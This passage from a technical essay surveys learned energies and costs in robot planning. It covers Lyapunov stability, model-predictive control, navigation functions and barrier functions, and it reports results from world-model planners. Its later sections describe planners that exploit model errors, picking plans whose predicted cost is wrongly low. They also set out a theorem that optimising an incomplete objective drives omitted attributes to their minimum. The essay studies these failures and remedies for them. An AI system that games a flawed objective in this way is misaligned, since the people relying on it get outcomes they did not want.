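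Bai and Xiong tried using the learned cost far from the block and plain distance close to it. This reached 78%, below the 86% for plain distance throughout. In a separate study with five independently trained models, plain distance again did better, at 76% against 71%. The temporal training still helped on Cube, where plain distance worked much better on the retrained latents than on LeWorldModel's.

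Plain distance is a reasonable cost near the goal but a poor one farther away, even in tasks that involve contact. You et al. kept LeWorldModel frozen and built a graph that links each training latent to its nearest neighbours. Their cost is the length of the shortest path through the graph, except near the goal, where it is plain distance. With PushT goals 25 steps away, planning with either cost succeeded in about 91% of trials. At 100 steps, the graph cost succeeded in 28% and plain distance in 13%, and on Cube the figures were 51% and 35%. In TwoRoom at 75 steps, the graph cost raised success from 27% to 95%.

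Even with exact predictions, the graph failed on many PushT and Cube trials. You and colleagues point out that a gripper holding a cube can lift it, but a gripper a few millimetres away can't. If the encoder places those two states close together, no distance between latents will separate them well. The graph's links also have no direction, so it can't represent changes that are harder to undo than to make.

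Another weakness of a learned cost is that it must score latents generated by the predictor. Singh trained a cost on step counts between real frames and used it in TwoRoom with goals 100 steps away. On one copy of LeWorldModel, it raised success from 26% to 98%, while a simpler cost, the straight-line distance between decoded positions, reached 88%. On the original developers' copy, whose predictions were less accurate, the decoded positions did better, reaching 70%, compared with 34% for the learned cost, even after training on predicted latents, and 14% for plain latent distance. Sommer and Schilling also found that the benefit of a learned cost depended on the model. With the cross-entropy method and goals 100 steps away in TwoRoom, their quasimetric-style cost raised success from 13% to 73% on LeWorldModel, but on another joint-embedding model success went from 52% to 49%.

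### What an exact distance would leave out

Suppose training did recover the exact cost-to-go between every pair of states. The delivery robot would then have the correct costs for both routes, 40 steps through the ward and 60 around the building, and it would go through the ward. The theory allows steps to have different costs, so a designer could assign a cost of 2 to each step in the ward. The ward route would then cost up to 80, and the robot would go around. But the designer chose the 2, so the distance would now include the same judgement about lateness and disturbance that a weighted sum would.

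A harder problem is that the distance is measured to a given goal and doesn't measure whether that goal is desirable. If the goal includes a fallen block, a planner using an accurate distance will knock the block over as efficiently as it can. Scoring plans by the goal's likelihood has the same limitation.

A directed distance can help judge a plan in one way, by showing how hard the plan would be to undo. Before the robot drops from the ledge, its designer could have it check the distance back up, which is 20. But a planner that minimises only the distance to a goal on the ground doesn't check the distance back, so it would drop from the ledge even if there were no way to return.

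## When lowering an energy makes a system stable

Whether the robot reaches the goal and stays there depends on how its distance to the goal changes as it moves, so even knowing that distance exactly isn't enough. Control engineers call a resting point asymptotically stable if a system that starts near it stays near it and eventually settles there. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove this kind of stability without calculating the system's path.

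### Lyapunov's conditions

Let the resting point be 0. The proof needs a function V that is zero there, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the system takes. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, use a version that also sets the speed:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) \le \rho\, V(x_t), \quad 0 \le \rho < 1$$

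With ρ = 0.9, V loses at least 65% of its value in ten steps and eventually drops below any positive level. A system can satisfy conditions of this kind without computing V or trying to lower it, as a marble does when it rolls to rest in a bowl.

### A network of two units

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 as a model of memory, has an energy that plays this role. Each unit is +1 or −1, and at its turn it takes the sign of the weighted input from the others. Dai and Du note that if the connections are symmetric, the network has a global energy. For two units joined by a connection of strength 1, it is

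$$E = -x_1 x_2$$

which is −1 when the units agree and +1 when they disagree. Suppose the network starts at (1, −1), with energy 1. If unit 1 updates, it copies unit 2, and the network moves to (−1, −1), with energy −1. Further updates change nothing. If unit 2 goes first, the network rests at (1, 1) instead.

In a larger network, changing unit i from x to x′ changes the energy by −(x′ − x) times the unit's input. A unit flips only to match the sign of its input, so each flip lowers the energy. Since the network has finitely many states, the flips must eventually stop.

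Whether the network settles depends on the update rule as much as on the energy. If both units update at once, a network that starts at (1, −1) alternates between that state and (−1, 1), and its energy stays at 1. If unit 1 copies unit 2 but unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, the connections are no longer symmetric, and the network cycles through all four states even when the units update in turn. With random updates at temperature 1, each unit copies the other only 88% of the time, so the network keeps leaving its lowest-energy states.

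### Why minimising predicted cost is not enough

A planner lowers an energy by comparing plans at a single moment. This doesn't guarantee that the energy will decrease from one moment to the next, as Lyapunov's condition requires.

Suppose the cart is at position 1 and its goal is at 3. The planner chooses two moves, and the cost depends only on the cart's final position. The plans (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have a cost of 0. If the planner picks (0, 2), the cart waits for one step and the planner faces the same choice again. It can pick (0, 2) every time, so the cart may never move even though every chosen plan has a cost of 0.

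Adding a cost for every step spent away from the goal removes that tie, but a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can still get stuck. For example, suppose a robot is at position 2, its goal is at 0 and there is a patch of mud at position 1. At each step it can stay put or move one position, and the cost depends on where it starts the step: 2 at position 2, 5 in the mud and 0 at the goal. Reaching the goal costs 7 in total. If the planner looks three steps ahead, waiting costs only 6, so the robot stays put and makes the same choice each time it replans. If the planner looks four steps ahead, any plan that starts with waiting costs at least 8, so the robot heads for the goal.

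### A terminal cost that makes the proof work

The standard remedy in model-predictive control is to charge for the state in which the plan ends. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, gives the objective as

$$J = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_j, u_j) + F(x_N)$$

where ℓ is the cost of one step, u_j is an action and F is the terminal cost. The step cost must be zero at the goal and grow with distance from it. From every permitted end state x, some action u must lead to another permitted end state f(x, u) with

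$$F(f(x,u)) \le F(x) - \ell(x,u)$$

So F must equal or exceed the remaining cost, at least where plans may end. For the robot near the mud, F can be 7 at position 2, 5 at position 1 and 0 at the goal. A planner that looks only one step ahead now compares 2 + 7 = 9 for staying with 2 + 5 = 7 for moving, so it moves.

The proof compares the new plan with what remains of the old one. After the first action, the robot could follow the rest of its old plan and add the action u that the condition supplies. This saves ℓ(x₀, u₀), and the extra step costs no more than the reduction in F. If V(x) is the lowest possible J from x, the new best plan can't cost more than this extended one, so

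$$V(x_1) \le V(x_0) - \ell(x_0, u_0)$$

With suitable upper and lower bounds on V, the optimal cost is therefore a Lyapunov function. For the robot, the optimal cost falls from 7 to 5 to 0, while the immediate cost rises from 2 to 5 in the mud before falling to 0.

By the same argument, the robot can reach the goal without finding the best plan. If the planner keeps the extended old plan as a candidate and replaces it only with a plan that has a lower total, the total still falls by at least ℓ at every step. This is useful for the cross-entropy method, which rarely finds the exact optimum, but the planner must have the extra action that extends the old plan.

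Grüne also covers planners with no terminal cost. Suppose that, for every horizon, the lowest total cost from any state is at most γ times the cost of the current step, with γ above 1. His formula then guarantees stability for a horizon N if

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{\gamma - 1}\right)^{N-1} > \gamma$$

This requires 3 steps for γ = 2 and 23 for γ = 10. For the mud, γ is 3.5 and the formula gives 5 steps, one more than the robot needs.

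Plain latent distance generally doesn't meet the condition for a terminal cost. In TwoRoom, for example, it has local minima far from the goal, where no small move can reduce F. An exact cost-to-go satisfies the condition with equality, but a learned one may violate it at particular states even if its average error is small.

### What model error does to the proof

"Nominal" in Grüne's title means that the model's error is small enough to ignore. The proof relies on this when it treats the predicted next state as the real one. If the real state can differ from the predicted one by up to δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, V can be up to Lδ higher than in the proof.

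Lutkus and colleagues work out the consequence for a controller designed in a learned latent space. Let z be the latent of the real state, and let δ be the largest error of the latent model over one step. Then

$$V(z_{t+1}) \le \rho V(z_t) + L\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(z_t) \le \rho^t V(z_0) + \frac{L\delta}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5 and Lδ = 1, if V starts at 10, its upper bound falls to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 over the next four steps and approaches 2. The system approaches a region around the goal, but the proof doesn't cover its behavior inside that region. Halving the model's error would lower the bound's limit from 2 to 1.

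The floor disappears if the error shrinks fast enough near the goal. For example, if Lδ is never more than 0.1V, a system with ρ = 0.85 still loses at least 5% of V per step. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) gives explicit limits on model error, horizon and discounting that keep a planner with quadratic step costs exponentially stable. In its analysis, stability counteracts the build-up of prediction errors, so the robustness bounds hold for every horizon.

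A small latent doesn't guarantee a small state either. If an encoder reduced two numbers to their sum, the state (5, −5) would have the same latent as the goal at (0, 0). Lutkus and colleagues show that any smooth encoder whose latent has fewer dimensions than the state fails to detect changes in some directions near the goal. Encoding a single image creates a similar problem, because a pendulum swinging quickly through the upright position looks the same as one at rest there.

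Some methods change the learned model or the planner to restore a guarantee. *LILAD* (2025) trains a dynamics model and a Lyapunov function V together, and the pair satisfies the Lyapunov conditions on most training samples. Where a prediction violates them, the method multiplies it by a factor chosen so that V falls as required. This stabilises the model but not the real system. If a real state grows by 10% per step, shrinking the prediction only makes it wrong, so the correction suits only systems already known to be stable. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) instead builds a planner for latent models learned from images. The planner allows for error by checking which latent states the system could reach.

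### Obstacles and false resting points

Stability is much easier to prove for a robot that simply moves down the slope of an energy, because the energy falls wherever the slope isn't zero. In the 1980s the roboticist Oussama Khatib used this idea in his potential fields, where a goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. But the slope can also be zero away from the goal, and the robot can get stuck there.

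Take a goal at 0 and an obstacle at 2. To the right of the obstacle, let the energy be

$$E(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{3}{x-2}, \qquad E'(x) = x - \frac{3}{(x-2)^2}$$

The slope of E is zero at x = 3. It is positive to the right of 3 and negative between 2 and 3, so the robot moves to 3 from either side and never reaches 0. E − 7.5 is a Lyapunov function for x = 3, so the robot is stable there even though the goal is x = 0.

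A robot confined to a line can't go around the obstacle, but in a plane it may be able to, depending on the obstacle's shape. If the repulsion comes from a single point and depends on the distance to it, (3, 0) becomes a saddle, because the energy rises if the robot moves towards or away from the obstacle but falls if it moves sideways. A slight sideways nudge then sends the robot around. If the obstacle is a long wall, moving sideways only takes the robot further from the goal, so (3, 0) is a local minimum and the robot returns to it after a slight nudge.

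Repulsion can also shift the robot's resting point away from the goal. On the left of the obstacle, with repulsive energy 3/(2 − x), the robot settles at about −0.49 instead of at the goal, 0. Khatib's repulsion is zero beyond a set distance from the obstacle, which prevents this shift if the goal is farther away than that.

### Navigation functions

Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon showed around 1990 how to remove the false minima. A navigation function is smooth, has its only minimum at the goal and takes the same highest value on every boundary. Its other flat points are isolated, and almost no starting position leads to them. For a round room with separate round obstacles, they used

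$$\varphi(q) = \frac{\|q-g\|^2}{\left(\|q-g\|^{2k} + \beta(q)\right)^{1/k}}$$

where q is the robot's position and g the goal. The function β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall, and each factor is zero at the corresponding edge. So φ is 0 at the goal and 1 at every edge.

They proved that φ has no false minima once k is large enough. The k needed depends on the room. Suppose the room has radius 10, the goal is at the centre, and two obstacles of radius 1 have their centres at (4, 3) and (4, −3). With k = 1, a robot at (7, 0) moves away from the goal and stops at a false minimum near (7.9, 0). With k = 2, it drives between the obstacles to the goal. If the obstacles were at (6, 3) and (6, −3), k = 1 would be enough to avoid false minima on the line y = 0.

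A designer who doesn't know the layout can't just choose a huge k. In the first room, with k = 10, φ at (7, 0) differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the robot has almost no slope to follow.

No choice of k removes the saddles. Each obstacle has at least one, because some robots coming from behind it must pass on the left and others on the right, and under a smooth rule the robots that start in between can't do either. In practice, noise usually pushes a robot off a saddle, but the robot may stay there for a long time first.

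### One function for stability and safety

Khatib's method and navigation functions suit robots that can move in any direction. In 2016 Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed a counterpart for more general dynamics, the control Lyapunov–barrier function. Romdlony (2018), in *Stabilization with Guaranteed Safety of Nonlinear Systems*, defines it as a smooth function W that grows without limit far away and meets these conditions:

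- W is positive at every unsafe state.
- At every safe state except the goal, the system has some way to lower W.
- W is zero or negative somewhere.
- The region of safe states where W is positive doesn't touch the unsafe set.

If W starts at or below zero and keeps falling, it can't become positive, so the system never enters the unsafe set. The last condition covers the other safe starting points, because a system that starts there must pass through W = 0 before it could reach the unsafe set. By Romdlony's theorem, if small actions are also enough near the goal, one feedback formula brings the system to the goal from every safe starting point.

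Romdlony constructs W as another weighted sum, adding a Lyapunov function V, a barrier function B with weight λ, and a constant. B is positive on the unsafe set and has a constant negative value outside a region around that set. A large λ gives W the required signs but doesn't by itself ensure that the system can always lower W.

*Comment on "Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function"* (Braun and Kellett, 2020) shows that this fails for bounded unsafe sets. It states that the functions used in two of the 2016 propositions "cannot exist", and that the 2016 paper's examples therefore don't satisfy its own assumptions. Their longer preprint, *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, shows more generally that, with a continuously differentiable W, the claimed result can hold only if the unsafe set is unbounded.

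Navigation functions have saddles for the same reason. If every path starting on a large closed curve around the obstacle and the goal led to the goal, some paths would pass the obstacle on one side and some on the other. Paths under a continuous rule vary continuously with their starting points, so at least one starting point between the two groups can't lead to the goal. An unbounded unsafe set, such as everything beyond a long wall, doesn't force paths to split this way. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a suitable W exists for every unbounded set, and it doesn't rule out a controller that gets around a bounded one.

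Braun and Kellett test the construction on a simple system that can move in any direction. With the goal at the origin and an obstacle centred at (2, 2), a trajectory that starts on the diagonal behind the obstacle leads to a saddle point. With the obstacle at (2, 0), W has a local minimum behind it. Trajectories from a whole region around the axis then get stuck there, and noise may not free them. Braun and Kellett propose functions with kinks, which allow the controller to switch abruptly between left and right.

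Keeping safety as a separate constraint doesn't avoid the problem. A filter that only removes the part of a movement that would hit an obstacle can stop a robot directly behind that obstacle. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved that a common controller, which combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier constraint, can create stable resting points away from the goal, so a system can stay safe but never reach its goal. This can happen even in a linear system with one convex unsafe set. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) extends the analysis to several constraints and gives conditions for unwanted resting points where the edges of safe sets meet.

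More recent results are either more limited or give up smooth control. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) gives computer-checkable conditions under which one smooth function proves both properties, but only on the safe set that the barrier certifies. That set can't surround an obstacle, by the argument about paths. *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation* (2026) derives the function for the largest possible region from a differential equation, but the resulting feedback may be discontinuous.

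### Training an energy for descent

Most learned energies in recent robot planners have no such proofs. Their designers train the energy so that gradient descent works well on it. *Learning Navigable World Models via Latent Energy Shaping* trains the combined energy between a start and a goal to form a "convex-like basin", so that descent reliably finds the next latent to aim for. The paper reports that this makes long-horizon planning possible. *Planning as Descent* (2025) trains an energy over whole latent trajectories by running the same descent it later uses to plan, so training shapes the gradients that the planner will follow.

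This helps with local minima during the search. But even when the search converges on a plan, the robot may not reach its goal, as with the cart's plan to wait and then move.

*EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in a robot that acts without a world model. It trains a transformer to compute a compatibility energy, which is low for action sequences that fit the camera images and resemble human demonstrations. Training starts from random actions, takes several steps down the energy's slope and penalises the distance from the demonstrated actions after each step. In use, the policy stops when the slope is nearly flat or after a maximum of 20 steps, so difficult situations can get more computation.

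On some tasks it needed two steps, while Diffusion Policy, the standard method used for comparison, needed 100. The table gives success rates from this paper and from a later test by another group, *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026). In Tool Hang, a simulated arm has to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it.

| Test | EBT-Policy | Diffusion Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
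| Davies and colleagues, Tool Hang | 68% | 44% |
| Davies and colleagues, folding a towel with real arms | 86% | 10% |
| *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Tool Hang | 58.6% | 77.2% |
| *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, average of five simulated tasks | 78.8% | 91.2% |

The later test reverses the ranking. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion baseline did worse than in its original paper, and that Diffusion Policy is still better at stable training and at handling several valid ways to act. They also report its learning speed inconsistently. It reached 100% success after 90 epochs according to a figure caption, but never exceeded 60% in 100 epochs according to the text. The small number of steps is therefore better supported than the higher success rate.

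Most strikingly, EBT-Policy recovered from failed actions in the Tool Hang task. The hook sometimes missed and turned into a position that the demonstrations didn't contain. Diffusion Policy then let go of the tool, while EBT-Policy repositioned it and tried again, although nobody had trained it to retry. EBT-Policy's energy was high after the miss and fell as the second attempt succeeded.

Davies and colleagues suggest that descent on a fixed energy pulls unfamiliar situations back towards familiar ones. That is plausible, but they saw the behaviour in one simulated task and give no recovery rate. The descent also changes only the planned actions while the image stays fixed. Training does not require the energy to fall from one image to the next, as it would have to if it were a Lyapunov function. An image of a tool lying on the floor could have a low energy if the policy were confident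 about what to do next, even if the task was going badly.

*Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) measured recovery more systematically, in a robot that uses learned energies to choose among several policies for standing and walking. In 503 simulated episodes, a push toppled the robot when it used a fixed standing policy. With the same pushes and terrain, the robot stayed up in 94.6% and 96.8% of those episodes when it used two versions of the energy-based method. In 197 episodes where the robot fell using another fixed policy, the two versions kept it up in 92.4% and 93.4%. These comparisons overstate the method's advantage because they leave out any pushes that the robot survived with a fixed policy but not with the new method. They do show that switching policies can prevent most of these falls, but a Lyapunov proof would have to cover every push up to a stated strength, including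 untested ones.

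## What happens when a planner searches hard against a learned energy

An energy that is easy to descend helps a planner only if its low points are good plans. Every learned energy has errors, and a planner is more likely to select plans whose energy is wrongly low, because it keeps the plans with the lowest energy. Some of the plans it keeps are good, and others only look good because of these errors.

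### How search finds the model's errors

Suppose a model predicts the cost of 9,999 out of every 10,000 plans exactly and underestimates the cost of the remaining one by 20, enough to put it below all the others. The average error on randomly chosen plans is only 0.002. A planner that tries 100 random plans has about a 1% chance of trying a misjudged one. A planner that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. This is one reason Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a system is safe.

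Small errors also matter more as the search goes on. Let the predicted cost be the true cost plus an independent error, both Gaussian, with standard deviations σ_J and σ_e among the candidates. The share of a difference in predicted cost that is real is then, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Early candidates differ a lot, so with σ_J = 3 and σ_e = 1 the share is 90%. Once the search narrows to similar plans and σ_J falls to 1, the share is 50%. Errors of this kind make further search less useful but not harmful, since a lower predicted cost still means a lower true cost on average. A longer search is dangerous because of the rare large errors.

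*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* gives an example from Push-T, a block-pushing task, using the cross-entropy method to plan with LeWorldModel and the usual latent distance as the cost. The expert's recorded actions, used as a reference, had a latent cost of 4.75. The search found a plan with a lower cost of 4.40, but the plan's distance from the expert's controls reached 11.19, and its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest.

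This is suggestive, but it is only one search, and a plan can differ from the expert's and still work. The same planner solved 88% of Push-T trials in the paper's main test. Showing that search makes plans worse would require executing the plans.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the cross-entropy method for 30 iterations without replanning and executed its current plan in the simulator after each iteration. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, success with the DINO-WM world model peaked at 56% after 11 iterations. It fell to 39% after 30 iterations and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Between iterations 10 and 20, the share of a predicted cost difference that carried over to the true cost dropped from 85% to 44%.

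They also counted the problems that a planner solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. These made up between 14% and 68% of the solved problems in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six. The count somewhat overstates the damage, because a plan may have worked by luck at one iteration. The net decline from the best iteration to the last was large on Wall but only 4 percentage points on Cube and 3 on TwoRoom.

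Wall's training data also had a defect. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and the search exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%. The error had not shown up before planning because the model's validation loss looked normal.

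The model's predictions didn't reliably identify the bad plans either. Given one failing and one successful plan, the predicted cost identified the failing one 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, barely better than chance. The best of the other scores based on the predictions reached 63%. This makes sense, since the search had selected all of these plans because the model predicted they would reach the goal.

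Replanning hides much of the problem. The usual Wall protocol stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again. Under this protocol, the agent succeeded 88% of the time after two plans.

### Searching badly and searching too well

A planner can fail because it misses low-energy plans or because it finds a plan whose energy is wrongly low, and these failures need different remedies. Terver and colleagues compared four search methods on joint-embedding models: the cross-entropy method, another sampling method called NeverGrad, plain gradient descent, and Adam, a gradient method with adaptive step sizes. The cross-entropy method with Euclidean distance did best overall. Adam did best on Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks where heading straight for the goal usually works. On two-dimensional navigation and Push-T, both gradient methods did very poorly because they got stuck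 in local minima. NeverGrad converged more slowly, which worsened its navigation results, but it matched the cross-entropy method on the tasks for models trained on real robot data and needed no tuning.

Models that predicted long action sequences accurately did not always plan well, so this ranking of search methods partly reflects how well each one works on a given cost landscape. It doesn't show which methods avoid false minima.

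Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured that directly by subtracting the cost the model predicted for a plan from the cost the plan achieved in the simulator. On PointMaze, a navigation task, this gap grew as gradient descent went on, while the cross-entropy method had practically no gap. They concluded that sampling seems more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues also found that the cross-entropy method lost no solved problems on PointMaze, but 52% of them on Wall with the same type of model. The robustness therefore depends on the combination of task, model and method.

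### A second energy that has to agree

LEAP, the planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, adds a second energy to the latent distance. A small network D, trained on recorded states and then frozen, translates each predicted latent into a description of the physical state, such as positions and angles. The planner minimises

$$E(a) = \|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2 + \lambda\, \frac{1}{2d} \sum_{k=H-1}^{H} \|D(\hat{z}_k) - y_g\|^2$$

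where z_g is the goal's latent, y_g its physical description, d the number of values in that description and λ = 10. Neither term can be negative, so a low total requires both to be low. The second term covers the last two predicted states, which discourages plans that merely pass through the goal.

LEAP also changes the search. A network trained on expert data proposes an action sequence, which the planner refines with L-BFGS, a gradient method that estimates the curvature of the energy. The planner then clips the actions to the permitted range.

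LEAP raised average success from 77.5% to 94.8% in the main test, which had 100 trials on each of four tasks. The ablations, with 50 trials per task, show where the gain came from.

| Search and energy | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRoom | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy method, latent distance | 92% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 77.0% |
| LEAP's search, latent distance | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% | 91.0% |
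| LEAP's search, physical description only | 34% | 56% | 22% | 96% | 52.0% |
| LEAP's search, both energies | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 96.5% |

Of the 19.5 points gained, 14 came from the new search and 5.5 from the second energy. The paper reports no run that removes only the proposal, so the proposal's share of the 14 points is unknown. The choice of gradient method probably contributed little, because replacing L-BFGS with Adam still gave 93.0%. On Cube, the planner refined only one candidate, the proposal's prediction, and succeeded every time. I therefore expect that the proposal produced most of the gain.

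 The task with the clearest example of exploitation, Push-T, gained only 2 points from the whole system, well within the noise of 50 trials.

LEAP also needs someone to supply the goal's physical description as numbers, which the baseline doesn't have. The second energy penalizes a latent that looks close to the goal but decodes to the wrong position. But because both energies are computed from the same predicted latent, both will be low if the model wrongly predicts that the block reaches the goal.

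### Staying near demonstrated actions

*LeWAM* relies more heavily on demonstrations. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, train a world model and a policy together, so that the policy learns which actions people or scripts took in similar situations. The planner samples whole action sequences from the policy and improves them with a few gradient steps on

$$\|\hat{z}_H(a) - z_g\|^2 + 0.01\,\|a - a_{\text{sample}}\|^2$$

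up to constant factors. The second term discourages large departures from the sampled plan.

Across ten simulated tasks, this planner averaged 93.5% success, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. Most of the success came from the policy, which reached 86.7% alone on four of the tasks, and planning raised this to 91.5%. On Push-T, success stopped improving after five gradient steps, so the method works with very little search.

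Fu and colleagues also removed the policy and ran the cross-entropy method on the same kind of model. This version reached 84% on Push-T and 86% on Cube, while the full planner reached about 99% and 100% in a separate test. So good proposals help even when the predictions come from the same training method, but only where the demonstrations are relevant. With goals 100 steps away, the full planner still solved 82% of Cube trials but only 3% on a puzzle with interacting buttons.

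*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different model with the same name that applies the restriction more strictly. Its planner searches over the random noise that a diffusion policy turns into actions, so every candidate is one the policy could have produced.

### Repairing the model where the planner goes

Engineers can also train the model on the states that the search visits, instead of restricting the search. Agrawal and colleagues ran a gradient planner, recorded what its plans did in the simulator, and added those recordings to the training data. They compared this with adversarial training, which trains the model to predict well despite small changes to latents and actions, chosen to increase its prediction error as much as possible.

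| Training and search | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, gradient planner | 76% | 68% | 80% |
| Trained on the planner's own trajectories, gradient planner | 76% | 88% | 80% |
| Adversarial training, gradient planner | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Original model, cross-entropy method | 92% | 92% | 82% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one task and didn't reduce the gap between predicted and achieved cost. Adversarial training did reduce it, and made the energy a smoother function of the actions. Agrawal and colleagues infer that missing data isn't the main cause of the gap for gradient planners. The corrected labels on Wall show that bad data can still be the main cause for another planner.

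*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the recorded action with alternatives, which matches the planner's task of ranking actions, and reports a substantial drop in real planning error. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) tests the ranking with a rank correlation over all candidates. Because the cross-entropy method acts only on the few with the lowest energy, the paper also checks how far the predicted best 10% overlaps with the actual best 10%.

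### Penalising uncertain predictions

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made pessimism a standard defence in reinforcement learning from recorded data. MOPO replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for a given state and action. If u never underestimates that error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is a lower bound on the true total, so model error can't make a plan look better than it is. MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and ends the episode with a very low reward when a plan reaches an unknown pair.

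In practice, u often comes from the disagreement among several models, which can be small even when all of them are wrong. Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on Wall. Their own remedy, the round-trip check, uses a small network g that estimates from two successive predicted latents which actions would lead from one to the other. It adds the penalty

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t} \|g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\|^2$$

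where s(a_t) is the sum of the five actions planned between those latents. The check uses the sum because many different sequences of five actions connect the same two latents. The table gives the success of the final plan without replanning.

| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clip actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
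| Stop at an iteration chosen on other problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Clipping fails on Cube because the bad plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. The disagreement penalty probably falls short on Wall because all five predictors learned from data with the same faulty positions.

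The round-trip check brought no significant gain when the planner was already sound, and it sometimes made planning worse. On Push-T with one model, for example, success fell from 67% to 52%.

### Limiting the search with a temperature

A planner can also avoid extreme plans by sampling from the Gibbs distribution instead of taking the minimum. In the earlier example, the model underestimates the energy of one plan in 10,000 by 20. If those plans are otherwise typical, sampling at temperature T multiplies the weight of each by e^(20/T). Together they receive about 1.5% of the probability at T = 4, 69% at T = 2 and over 99.9% at T = 1. A high temperature therefore protects the planner, but the safe value depends on the size of the model's worst errors, which nobody knows in advance. A high temperature also makes the planner less able to choose plans that are truly good.

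The limit must apply to the whole search. If a planner reweights its candidates by e^(−J/T) n times, the combined weight is e^(−nJ/T), the same as reweighting once at temperature T/n. Model predictive path integral control uses Gibbs weights but recentres its samples at every iteration, so it has no fixed reference distribution. In tests by Tian and colleagues on Wall with DINO-WM, it lost 68% of the problems it had solved, compared with 52% for the cross-entropy method. Planning as inference keeps the reference fixed by measuring every departure from the same distribution of usual behaviour.

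### Wrong costs and incomplete costs

All these remedies assume that the cost would be right if the predictions were accurate. But a cost can also be incomplete, measuring some things correctly and leaving out others that matter. Running the plan helps distinguish inaccurate predictions from an incomplete cost. If the predicted cost is low but the achieved cost is high, the prediction is wrong. If both are low and the person is still unhappy, the cost is incomplete.

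Researchers usually compute the achieved cost with the model's own encoder. If the encoder discards the position of a block, the predicted and achieved costs can agree perfectly even if the block is on the floor. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* therefore treats this agreement as a test of consistency and measures task success separately.

*No Gaussian Required* (2026) describes a similar failure in scenes with several objects, where a plan can bring the robot's arm close to its goal position but leave the target object in the wrong configuration. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of omission in the usual success test for Cube, which checked only the block's position. With goals 25 steps away, a robot that did nothing passed 42.7% of the time, but only 2.7% after they added a check on the gripper's position.

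Uncertainty penalties don't help when the cost omits something that matters, because a model can predict a bad outcome with complete confidence. Demonstrations can help. If the people who recorded them took care not to break things, a planner that stays close to their actions will avoid some breakage too, even if its cost has no term for it.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed what happens when an agent optimises an incomplete objective without limit. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of the world's attributes, which compete for limited resources and each have a minimum value. The agent's objective rises with some of these attributes but omits at least one.

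They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher. The person's loss can be arbitrarily large if lowering any single attribute far enough ruins the outcome, whatever the others gain, and the minimums are low enough to allow this.

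Suppose a robot divides 10 units of effort between speed a and care b, and b can't fall below 0.01. The person's utility is log a + log b, but the robot's objective counts only speed. Moderate optimisation, from (2, 8) to (5, 5), raises utility from 2.8 to 3.2. Continuing to (9.99, 0.01) lowers utility to −2.3, even though the robot's objective rises throughout.

The assumptions leave room for several replies:

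- The loss may be limited. If utility is √a + √b, the same robot ends with a utility of about 3.3, compared with 4.2 at the start and 4.5 at best.
- The attributes may not compete. A robot that has to keep a cup upright to deliver its contents will protect the cup without being told to.
- A real planner stops long before the limit, particularly if it makes only five gradient steps from a demonstrated plan.

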